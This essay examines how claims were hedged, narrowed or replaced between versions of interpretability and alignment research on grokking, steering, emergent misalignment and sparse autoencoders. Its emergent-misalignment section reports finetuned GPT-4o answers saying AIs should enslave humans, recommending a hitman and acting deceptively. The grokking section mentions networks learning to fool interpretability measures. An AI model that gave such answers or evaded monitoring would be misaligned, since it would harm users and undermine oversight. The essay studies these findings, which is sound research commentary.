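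It doesn't refute Rimsky and colleagues, who asked whether steering adds anything to a model that already has a good prompt or some finetuning. A method can do worse than prompting and still be worth using alongside it. The original team's practical points from the first post also stand, since they don't depend on the method winning a benchmark. A steering vector takes up no room in the prompt, and a user can adjust its strength by degrees.

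## The main claim replaced and the speculation moved to an appendix: the grokking project

A neural network can memorise its training examples long before it can handle new ones. OpenAI researchers noticed an extreme case, called *grokking*, in small networks trained on arithmetic. The networks answered the training questions perfectly but kept failing on new ones through a long stretch of further training, then quite suddenly got those right too.

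In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published a research post about what happens inside a network during grokking. A paper followed on arXiv in January 2023, with three more authors, and ICLR accepted it for that year's conference. Unlike the activation addition team, Nanda's team did not have to withdraw a claim because new experiments contradicted it. The main experiments came out the same way in the post and the paper, but the paper made a different main claim about them.

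### How a small network adds

Nanda trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 plus 50 makes 37. He trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the network's weights towards zero during training and so favours solutions with smaller weights.

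The trained network adds numbers rather as one adds hours on a clock face. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and checks which answer fits the total. The angle for a number $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$, the *frequency*, sets how far round the circle each step goes. Angles past a full turn start again from zero, which takes care of the remainder. The adding relies on a standard trigonometric identity:

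$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so using both frequencies separates the two answers easily. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

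Nanda had not thought of this method beforehand. He found it by applying a Fourier transform to the network's weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A handful of the waves were large and the rest were close to zero.

### From phase changes to gradual growth

Nanda's "most important claim" in the post is that grokking "has a deep relationship to phase changes". He uses the term for a stretch of training in which a network's *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, stays roughly flat, drops fast, then levels off.

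He arrived at this by giving networks more data. When he trained on 95% of the pairs, the loss on training pairs and on unseen pairs fell together, but still suddenly. He saw similar drops when networks learned to add five-digit numbers, continue a repeated sequence, and pick out the largest number in a list. In each case he could then produce grokking by adding weight decay and cutting the training data to the right amount (about 700 examples for five-digit addition). He concluded that the sudden drop is a normal part of learning these tasks. When data is scarce, the network memorises first because that solution is easier to reach, and the loss on unseen examples drops late.

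*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, focuses on progress measures instead of the forum post's main claim. A *progress measure* is a quantity that improves steadily while the network's visible performance stays flat. The paper has two abstracts, which describe grokking differently.

| Text | How the authors describe grokking |
|---|---|
| Research post, August 2022 | It has "a deep relationship to phase changes" |
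| Abstract on ICLR's website | Progress measures "precede the grokking phase transition" |
| Abstract on arXiv | Gradual growth of a mechanism, "rather than being a sudden shift", then removal of the memorised parts |

The abstract on ICLR's website almost certainly comes from the anonymous submission of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The paper's OpenReview entry has the same abstract, along with boxes in which the authors certify that they have left out acknowledgements and any link that would identify them. The arXiv abstract comes from a version with names, acknowledgements and a statement of who did what. Someone modified the OpenReview entry in March 2023, after acceptance, but kept the older abstract. The camera-ready version could still contain the newer one, since authors can upload a new PDF without changing the abstract field.

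The main claim changed in two steps. By the time of the submission, progress measures had replaced phase changes as the main focus, but the submission still called grokking a phase transition. Only the arXiv abstract denied that grokking was a sudden shift, so anyone who cites the ICLR abstract for the gradual view is citing the wrong text.

Reviewers can't have caused the first step. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the new co-authors, had the idea of framing the work around progress measures, and Lawrence Chan was "invaluable" to the framing and technical writing. A response to reviewers or an edit by a co-author would explain the denial of a sudden shift equally well.

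### Whether the two claims conflict

They conflict less than the wording suggests, because they mostly describe different measurements. Nanda's phase change is a drop in the loss on unseen pairs. For the gradual view, the authors looked inside the network with two progress measures:

- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after the researchers delete the key frequencies from the network's output. A network that has only memorised barely uses those frequencies and loses little. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the trigonometric method.
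- *Restricted loss* is the loss after they delete everything except a constant and the key frequencies. If it falls, the trigonometric method is getting better at the task by itself.

The paper divides training into three phases, counted in *epochs*, or passes through the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls with the training loss | High |
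| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During the middle phase, the network is replacing its memorised solution with a trigonometric method, though nothing seems to change from the outside. It still scores badly on unseen pairs because the memorised solution interferes. Once the trigonometric method is good enough, weight decay removes the memorised solution, and the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply.

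The post already contained most of this. One of its key claims was that the circuits "smoothly develop well before grokking", which ruled out the idea that a network wanders at random until it finds a solution. In the paper, this became the main claim.

The post and the paper still differ on how the trigonometric method develops. The post has an extra stage, from about epoch 8,000 to 12,000, in which the method "rapidly develops in a phase change". Nanda based this on a measure he called trig loss, which is essentially the same as restricted loss. The paper has no such stage and says that the circuit forms well before grokking, although a figure caption mentions that restricted loss has an inflection point when grokking begins. Both texts describe a curve that falls slowly at first and then faster, but they emphasise different parts of it.

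The phrase "rather than being a sudden shift" is a little too strong, because performance on unseen pairs does shift suddenly, and the mechanism behind it starts growing faster at about the same time, after thousands of epochs of slower growth. The paper's conclusion also refers to continuous progress "prior to the grokking phase change".

Both measures also depend on hindsight, because the researchers had to finish training and see which frequencies the network had settled on before they knew which to delete. Nanda noted in the post that his calculation of excluded loss also used the unseen pairs, which makes it a slightly odd measure of training performance. The paper acknowledges that the researchers cannot predict when the transition will happen.

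### What the paper added

Several of the paper's additions had already appeared in rough form in the post. Nanda had replaced the network's output with a formula made of five waves and seen the loss fall from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The paper turns this into a systematic set of ablations, in which the team deleted each of the 56 possible frequencies from the output, one at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, presumably because the deleted parts were left over from memorising.

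The team did something similar one layer earlier, at the network's 512 neurons. It could describe 433 of them well with a single frequency each, and replacing those neurons with their simplified descriptions raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the ten directions that carry the key frequencies' signal to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. These ablations show that the network uses these waves and very little else. Finding the waves in the weights would not have shown this, because they might have been a by-product that the network doesn't use.

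Nanda looked at several networks for the post, "but not exhaustively", and listed more random seeds as future work. For the paper, the team analysed four more runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each resulting network used three or four frequencies, mostly different from those of the first network. All five runs finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs, but they grokked at different times.

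The team then varied the conditions:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on 30–50% of pairs | Grokking |
| Training on 60% or more | Immediate generalisation |
| Training on 10% or 20% | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| Two layers instead of one | Some grokking, with spikes in the loss |
| Modulus 53 | Grokking only with stronger weight decay |
| Modulus 109 | Same as 113 |
| Modulus 401 | No grokking at any setting tried |
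| No weight decay or other regularisation | No grokking |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons) instead of weight decay | Grokking at some settings |
| A penalty on the absolute size of weights (ℓ1) | No grokking |

With modulus 401, the networks either generalised at once or, with 10% of the pairs or fewer, never did. Grokking evidently needs a rather narrow set of conditions, as one would expect from the post's account, in which it appears only when the data slightly favours the general solution over the memorised one. The paper therefore contains better evidence for the post's main claim than the post did, but that evidence is in the appendices.

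The authors also conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used "some variation" of the trigonometric algorithm, but the fit varies. In the network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosine terms explain only 64% of the variation in the output, compared with over 90% in most of the others. The dropout networks don't show the same concentration on a few frequencies in their first and last layers.

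More experiments created more room for error. One appendix states that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower, but it gives average times of 3,000 epochs for the weakest setting and 20,000 for the strongest. The two figures were probably swapped. The mistake remained in the arXiv text after ICLR accepted the paper.

### Speculation in the appendix

The post labels its explanation of why phase changes happen "Speculation" and warns that it "could easily be totally wrong". The paper moves the explanation to Appendix E and calls the evidence "only suggestive".

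The puzzle is that many useful mechanisms in a network consist of several parts, each of which is useless without the others. Training improves a network by small steps, so it is unclear why it would ever begin to build the first part. Nanda considered three answers:

- *Lottery tickets*: a network's random starting weights happen to contain faint versions of many mechanisms, and training strengthens the useful ones.
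- *Random walk*: the weights drift about until they hit on a half-formed mechanism.
- *Evolution*: each part was useful for something else first, as a patch of light-sensitive skin was before the eye had a lens.

He argued that evolution couldn't be the full explanation. In the repeated-sequence task, the numbers are random except for the repeated stretch, so attending to the previous number is useless until a second part can use that information. The smooth growth before grokking counts against a random walk. That left lottery tickets as the best candidate. They would also explain the sudden drop, because improving each part helps more as the others improve, so progress speeds up.

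Appendix E keeps all of this but leaves out a direct hint of a lottery ticket. Nanda had pointed to Eric Michaud's finding that, even before training, the network's number representations look somewhat circular when viewed along the directions that matter at the end of training. In the comments, Nanda also conceded that a winning ticket in the starting weights is hard to tell apart from one that arises by chance in the first 200 steps.

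Appendix E leaves out the boldest speculation. Nanda had suggested that phase changes are everywhere, and that the smooth learning curves of large models are sums of many small drops, one for each mechanism. His evidence included five-digit addition, where the network learned each digit of the answer in a separate drop. Appendix D includes that result but not the general hypothesis. The discussion and appendices also leave out another tiny phase change, around epoch 43,000, that Nanda couldn't explain. Because of it, he had analysed the network as it was before that point.

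### The case for alignment

In the post's section on alignment relevance, Nanda admitted that he did the project because he was on holiday and got hooked on the puzzle, "so this is all post-hoc reasoning!" He thought grokking itself was probably not relevant to large language models, which rarely see the same data twice, but that phase changes might be. If most mechanisms form suddenly, a dangerous ability such as deceiving people could appear with little warning, and developers who test a model regularly during training might miss when it happens.

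"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" draws a more hopeful conclusion than the forum post from much the same experiments. Its abstract starts with abilities that emerge abruptly as networks grow, and argues that researchers can find continuous measures underneath. A developer who could watch a dangerous ability build up would then have some warning. The post's implication and the paper's are both reasonable, but the experiments don't establish either for a large model. The paper's conclusion says that its measures are specific to small networks on one task and took a lot of manual work to find.

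Appendix F continues the argument with three ways interpretability might help predict new abilities in larger models. Researchers might fully understand the important mechanisms, apply what they learn from small models to parts of large ones, or find measures that work without human understanding. Neither the appendix nor the conclusion mentions deception or the post's idea of training networks directly on interpretability measures, which Nanda expected to fail by default because the network would learn to fool the measure. On the submission form, however, the authors chose "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" as their area, a category whose examples begin with AI safety.

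### Two rejections and a spotlight

arXiv rejected Nanda's grokking post twice. He first uploaded a crude PDF printout, which the moderators labelled "Blog post". He then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use, and uploaded that version. After the second rejection, he gave up for the time being.

The rejections weren't a judgment on the quality of the research. A commenter reported that Thomas Dietterich, then an arXiv moderator, had liked the content. Another commenter suggested that the style was already close to a paper's and that the layout was probably to blame, but the second rejection suggests that layout wasn't the only problem. The text that arXiv finally accepted had different authors, structure and claims, so we can't tell which change led to its acceptance. ICLR later listed the paper in its "top 25%"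 category, also known as a spotlight.

In a later review of the project on LessWrong, Nanda called peer review and academic conventions "very tedious and irritating", but judged that the process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer. He also regretted, with a crying emoticon, that it had pushed some of the more interesting speculation into Appendix E. He gave most of the credit for the improvement to Chan, who did almost all the work of adapting the paper and ran the analyses of other seeds, architectures and moduli. His review is therefore better evidence for recruiting a skilled co-author, which a team could do without submitting to a conference, than for peer review.

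Nanda was similarly cautious about how much the conference had increased the paper's reach. Other papers cited the work more than 100 times in less than a year, but he suspected that many did so only to show that the field exists. He thought that academic publication probably accounted for less than half of the benefit in attracting people to the field, and that a Twitter thread with 300,000 views had mattered more.

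### Later findings about the algorithm

Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed that networks learn modular addition through a few frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler two-layer network on addition modulo 23 and found the same wave pattern in every run. Each of the network's 512 neurons settled on a single frequency.

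The claim to have "fully" reverse engineered the network, which appears in the post and in both abstracts, has needed more qualification. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second algorithm, which also places numbers on a circle. In the "Clock", Nanda's algorithm, the network multiplies waves together to add the angles. In the "Pizza", it averages the two points, which gives a position inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that position. This requires only absolute values, which are easier for such networks to compute than products. The score for an answer becomes

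$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor doesn't appear in the Clock. When $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average falls near the centre, so the factor is close to zero and that frequency provides almost no information about the answer. The network must use its other frequencies for such pairs. Small transformers with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight, use the Pizza.

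The appendix's conclusion that all the networks use "some variation" of one algorithm is just vague enough to remain true despite this. The two algorithms share the frequencies but not the multiplication. A reader who knows only the 2023 paper could easily assume that any network that has grokked addition works like a Clock.

Parts of each algorithm also remained unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the Pizza researchers had checked what the network's middle layer does by running every possible input, but had not explained how the layer does it. Work by He and colleagues makes a similar point about how neurons combine. Each neuron gives a noisy, biased signal, but they show that neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel as in a majority vote and the network gets the right answer.

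Other researchers have argued that the two algorithms are the same at a deeper level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as approximate forms of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical way to identify a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the two kinds of network represent numbers with shapes from a single family. This work revives the idea that networks trained on the same task converge on the same solution, though so far only for modular addition. Researchers have a related dispute about networks that learn group operations. The number of algorithms depends on how much detail one includes, and the difference between Clock and Pizza still matters for predicting which pairs of numbers a particular network has difficulty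 with.

### Sudden or gradual, as of 2026

Both descriptions of grokking have gained support since the paper, again from different measurements.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) provides the strongest recent support for the gradual view. It describes idealised networks built from the positions of the waves in the weights of real networks that had memorised their training data but couldn't yet generalise. The idealised networks answered a substantial share of questions correctly. In an extreme case, where wrong labels in the training data had kept the real networks at 0.40% accuracy, the idealised ones reached 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. Some of the improvement came from the researchers, who knew what form the algorithm should take and replaced messy waves with clean ones. But they couldn't have done this if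 the weights had contained no trace of the algorithm.

Methods from physics have supported the phase-transition view. In a true phase transition, the change should get sharper as the system grows, and the curves for different sizes should cross at about the same point. A steep curve alone isn't proof, because an ordinary smooth change can look steep too. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for both signs on modular addition, using the modulus as the system size. They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 moduli and 10 amounts of training data, and measured how far each network's internal representations had concentrated in a few directions.

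The curves sharpened and crossed when the training set contained roughly 40% of all pairs, and the results clearly favoured a transition over the smooth alternative that the team tested. But the team measured each network at the end of training, so the transition is between networks trained on different amounts of data. This supports Nanda's observation in the post that there is a crossover point between too little data and enough. The arXiv abstract denies that the change within one training run is sudden, and this result doesn't show otherwise. The 40% figure isn't universal either, since Nanda's team found that networks with modulus 401, a different architecture and a different training method generalised from 20% of the pairs.

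In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) does look at the moment of generalisation. Wang studied gradients, which determine how training adjusts a network's weights, in models of eight sizes. The paper reports that the gradients' effective dimension crosses a critical value just as generalisation begins. This is compatible with a slow build-up, because one quantity can grow steadily while another crosses a threshold.

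The progress measures have had a more mixed reception. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider those based on Fourier analysis too complex to be practical. They propose the average distance between the network's representations of neighbouring numbers, such as 41 and 42, which requires no knowledge of the key frequencies. They report that it moves almost exactly with the loss on unseen pairs. That makes it convenient, but it lacks much of the appeal of excluded loss, which changed while the loss on unseen pairs did not. Gu and colleagues also argue that weight decay isn't sufficient for grokking, since the choice of training pairs limits how accurate the network can become. This fits the 2023 paper, which found that limited data and some kind of regularisation were both necessary.

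The field still uses both vocabularies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, discusses progress measures in a section headed "Phase Transitions and Emergence".

### How the speculation has fared

Appendix E contains some of the ideas that later researchers took up. Its first part argues that weight decay eventually favours the general solution because that solution achieves the same loss with smaller weights. Another team later developed this into a theory of how efficient competing circuits are and tested its predictions. One of its members told forum readers that the resulting paper was basically an "elaboration, formalization, and confirmation" of Nanda's theory.

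The lottery ticket idea has received partial support. In the post, Nanda asked why a network settles on certain frequencies and not others. In a 2026 paper on two-layer networks, he and his colleagues attribute this to what they call a lottery ticket mechanism.

Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that was strongest and best aligned in the random starting weights wins. He and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of the network. The result is narrower than Nanda's speculation, which was about how mechanisms with several interdependent parts get started at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that the proof assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and so doesn't explain why training finds waves. The paper tries to derive that from the training data.

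The idea that phase changes are everywhere remains largely untested in large models, and Nanda has become more cautious about it. In the self-review he described grokking as a fragile state that needs just the right settings and many passes over the same data. He still thought grokking gave some hints that individual mechanisms form suddenly, but he wanted much more evidence from real models. He suggested that an ability like "true reasoning" is plausibly a mixture of many mechanisms, each with its own transition, so a model is unlikely to grok it all at once.

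## Claims hedged, narrowed or widened between versions

When the grokking post became a paper, Nanda's team replaced its main claim with a different one. This can look like caution because the paper no longer leads with what the post asserted. At least four different kinds of change can look like greater caution or ambition, and readers tend to describe any rewording as one or the other, but the changes matter in different ways to anyone who wants to rely on the work.

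### Four kinds of change

Suppose a team tests a training method on two language models and writes, "Our method makes language models more honest." In the next version, the team might weaken the verb, reduce the scope, make a different claim, or make a stronger one based on new evidence. To tell which has happened, it helps to imagine a result that would count against the old wording and ask whether it would also count against the new wording.

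| Change | New wording | Imagined result | Does it count against the new wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker verb, same evidence | "Our results suggest that the method makes language models more honest" | Another team repeats the experiment on the same models and finds no effect | Yes, though the authors were less sure to begin with |
| Smaller scope | "The method makes the two models we tested more honest" | The method fails on a third model | No, but it counted against the old wording |
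| New claim in place of the old | "The method makes models easier to monitor" | The same two models lie as often as before | No, because the new claim is about something else |
| Stronger claim, new evidence | "The method makes models more honest than any rival method does" | A rival works slightly better | Yes, but the old claim would have survived it |

The words "can" and "may" change what would refute a claim, though they look like mild hedges. "The method can make models more honest" is true if the method works in one case, so failures elsewhere don't refute it. If "may" replaces "can", almost no result could count against the claim.

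New experiments may not be enough to support a stronger claim. The activation addition paper added experiments when it strengthened its claim to "state of the art", but the ranking relied on figures from different models.

### Emergent misalignment: from preprint to *Nature*

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that finetuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways. The preprint and a LessWrong post announcing it appeared together in February 2025, and an ICML paper followed that summer. In January 2026, *Nature* published a further article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

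The team finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained undisclosed security flaws. The finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user asked for its philosophical thoughts about AIs, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the finetuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

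| | Preprint, post and ICML paper, 2025 | *Nature* article, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs* | *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* |
| Verb in the abstract | "induces" (post), "leads to" (ICML) | "causes" |
| Models | GPT-4o and some open models | Also GPT-4.1 and a base model |
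| Misaligned answers | 20% for GPT-4o | Roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for GPT-4.1 |
| Controls for the code experiment | Secure code; insecure code that the user had asked for; training to comply with harmful requests | The same |
| Open questions and limits | What drives the effect, and how to predict and prevent it | The cause remains open; the test questions may not predict practical harm; most of the datasets in follow-up work are at least partly synthetic |

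The titles make much the same claim. Both contain "can", so a model that stays well behaved after such training wouldn't refute either. The new title drops the coined name and spells out "LLMs", presumably for *Nature*'s wider readership. Like the titles, the abstracts use causal verbs throughout, which the controls justify because similar training on secure code didn't have the effect.

*Emergent Misalignment* states in the abstract of its ICLR workshop version that the model "asserts that humans should be enslaved" and "acts deceptively". In *Nature*, it states that such models "can claim" this and can behave deceptively. The evidence for GPT-4o was the same, so only the wording was softened. The softer wording is also more accurate, because about four in five of the model's answers were not misaligned.

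The claim about the most informative control also became weaker. In this control, the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The abstract of the ICML paper by Betley and colleagues states that giving such a reason "prevents" the misalignment. The *Nature* article states only that none of the controls led to "similar" misaligned behaviour. A few bad answers from a control model would count against the first wording but not the second.

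#### More models, and a condition on the effect

The article also claims the effect for more models, with new evidence from the newer GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers about half the time. The preprint had already reported an experiment that produced the effect without any code. The team asked GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while continuing number sequences, then finetuned a fresh copy on the 14,927 resulting sequences, which often included numbers like 666 and 911. The fresh copy never received the instruction to be evil, but it also gave misaligned answers. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary or "helpful" GPT-4o gave almost none.

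These experiments also showed that how often the effect appears depends a lot on how the question is asked. Models trained on the evil numbers misbehaved most when the questions had the same format as the training data. Insecure-code models, including some that had seemed fine before, misbehaved more when asked to reply in Python. The evil-numbers models show that the effect isn't limited to code, and by 2026 the team had found it in more models than it first reported. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)", which is probably a better summary than "broad" alone.

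The article's abstract could mislead readers about how often the models it names give misaligned responses. It gives GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as examples of affected models, then reports misaligned responses in "as many as 50% of cases". That figure is for GPT-4.1, which the abstract doesn't mention. GPT-4o's rate was about 20%, and the Qwen model's rate on the main questions is below 10% in the article's plots.

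A commenter on the LessWrong post for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, objected more broadly that every large headline rate depended on hand-picked questions, answers in Python format, or some other choice that favoured the result. A Qwen model had reached only 4–5%, and the follow-up's replication got 6%. But by the commenter's own account, the Qwen rate was the same on questions the team had registered in advance, so choosing the questions can't have inflated that figure. The follow-up also reached rates of up to 40% with other training data, such as bad medical advice. A rate of 5% is enough to support a claim that a model "can" behave this way, but not the impression of a generally malicious model that readers may get from the most quoted examples.

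#### Different wording within one article

The *Nature* article also hedges its results for a base version of the Qwen model, which Alibaba had not trained to chat. The authors finetuned this model to see whether the effect depends on chat training. It answered everything in code, so they put each question inside a request to write a web app. They then had to separate misaligned answers from code that was merely insecure, which was hard when, for example, the code displayed a pop-up reading "join my cult". They raised their coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and advised readers to treat the absolute numbers with caution.

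The results section says the experiment "suggests" that the extra training isn't required, while the introduction describes the same experiment as "ruling out the popular hypothesis" that the effect depends on a developer's particular techniques. One clear case would be enough to rule that out, but the paper's caveats about its numbers are a reason to prefer "suggests".

The article's account of training is more confusing. The introduction describes the ability to write insecure code as "closely intertwined" with misalignment, but the results section describes the two as "not tightly coupled". The model began learning to write insecure code first. After around 40 training steps, its misalignment became distinguishable from that of a secure-code model, and from then on both the skill and the misalignment kept growing. A developer who stopped training early enough to avoid the misalignment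 would therefore lose much of the skill. Either phrase can describe this result, but quoting only one could mislead readers.

The word "emergent" in the name is itself a claim, because machine learning researchers use it for behaviour found only in models of sufficient size or ability. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* includes a note explaining the choice of word. The team's results fit this usage loosely, since weaker models showed the effect much less. But the article cites other researchers who found the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, so it seems to grow with size rather than appear above some threshold.

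Press officers and journalists then made their own changes. In its news release, the publisher said that models trained to behave badly on a narrow task "may generalize" this behaviour. Scimex, a science news site, carried the release in *AIs behaving badly* and wrote in its headline that such an AI "will become bad" at unrelated tasks. Neither had evidence beyond the article, which uses "can" in its title.

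### Sparse autoencoders: from toy data to language models

"Emergent Misalignment" kept its central claim for almost a year. The claims in research on sparse autoencoders changed more, partly because the first report described an early version of the idea.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to work out what the model is doing. One explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features, or concepts, than it has neurons. It can do this by using overlapping directions in its activations, one for each feature. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

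A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It learns a dictionary of them and rebuilds each list of activations from as few as possible. In one standard version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original list, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\mathbf{c}$ contains the amounts of each direction used. The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises using too many directions. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance.

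#### The interim report of December 2022

The AI safety company Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* introduced the approach to many alignment researchers. The team first made artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. To imitate a real network, they made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. Because they knew the true features, they could check whether the autoencoder recovered them, and to their "slight surprise" it did. This worked even when the dictionary had up to eight times as many entries as there were true features.

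They then turned to a small six-layer language model. Nobody knew its true features, so they looked for three signs that had worked on the toy data. The first was *dead neurons*, dictionary entries that never become active, which had appeared when the dictionary was too large. The second was a range of settings where the loss hardly changed. The third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes.

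None of the signs was clear for the language model. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, and even the largest had no dead neurons. The team took the lack of dead neurons as "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with 256 dimensions held over 100,000 features, or almost 400 per dimension. They told readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt" and listed seven possible reasons why the language model behaved differently from the toy data. They did not compare their method with rival methods on the language model.

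#### The preprint changes its second claim

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the interim report, supervised the project. The team posted three arXiv versions in under three weeks, and the abstract changed between versions.

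| | Interim report, December 2022 | arXiv v1, 15 September 2023 | arXiv v3, 4 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | The method recovers known features in toy data | It finds more interpretable features than alternatives do | Same as v1 |
| Second claim | None firm | Removing features allows "precise model editing" | The features pinpoint the causes of one behaviour "to a finer degree than previous decompositions" |
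| Compared with | The known features | Four other sets of directions for interpretability; two erasure methods for editing | The same four for interpretability; principal component analysis and a non-sparse dictionary for pinpointing |

The editing claim had its own section in v1, with "surgical concept erasure" in the heading. Cunningham and colleagues had Pythia-410M predict the stereotypical gender for a first name, then removed single features to prevent the prediction. Removing some features in the early layers worked better than LEACE, an established erasure method, and disturbed the model less.

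The comparison was somewhat uneven because the team had picked its features partly by how well removing them disrupted that task, though on separate examples from the final test. LEACE is designed instead to hide a concept from any simple classifier that reads the activations.

By v3, a stronger version of an experiment from later in v1 had replaced the erasure experiment. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The team ran the model on a similar sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied over some of the resulting features, and counted how many it took to change the prediction. They needed fewer than with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding directions. But the sparsest dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how closely they could match the target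 prediction.

The abstract of v3 replaces the claim in v1 with a different one, though a reader might take the missing word "surgical" for a hedge. If another team showed that LEACE erases gender more cleanly, that would contradict v1's abstract but not v3's. The authors don't explain the change in v3, and it probably came too soon for conference reviewers to have asked for it.

ICLR's website uses the v3 wording of the abstract but lists the authors in a different order. Reference lists may therefore cite the paper as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), which can be mistaken for a separate study.

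#### "Highly interpretable" features

The claim about interpretability stayed the same between versions. The title describes the features as "highly interpretable", but the abstract describes them as more interpretable than those from other approaches, which is the claim the experiments address.

To measure this, the team had GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and describe what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect description would get 1. The first five features in the dictionary, which is in arbitrary order, scored between −0.11 and 0.57 and averaged about 0.31.

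Those scores are respectable for this kind of test, but "highly" is generous. On average, the features scored better than random directions, the model's own neurons or dimensions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Their lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they hardly beat the baselines. The paper suggests that the automated scoring may be worse at describing later features, which is plausible, but that would still leave the claim without much evidence in those layers.

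The paper also makes a stronger claim about superposition than the interim report. Conjecture concluded that the method recovers true features "at least in toy data", while Cunningham and colleagues conclude in the abstract that it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models". Their new evidence showed that the features were interpretable and useful for locating a behaviour, but they had no way to check whether these were the features the model really uses. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, so the dictionary was missing a lot.

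The team expressed more doubt in an appendix. As they varied $\alpha$, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no point that stood out as the right balance. They wrote that this gives "some evidence that there is not a single correct way" to split up the activations, but that confirming it would take many more experiments. If so, there may be no definite set of features for the method to recover. The abstract does not mention this possibility.

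The paper also gives a reason to doubt the figure of 100,000. Cunningham and colleagues studied the same kind of intermediate layer as Conjecture, though in a different model, and got many dead features with dictionaries only twice as large as the layer. Evidently, whether dead features appear depends on how researchers train the autoencoder, so their absence is weak evidence of how many real features there are.

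### How the method did in later tests

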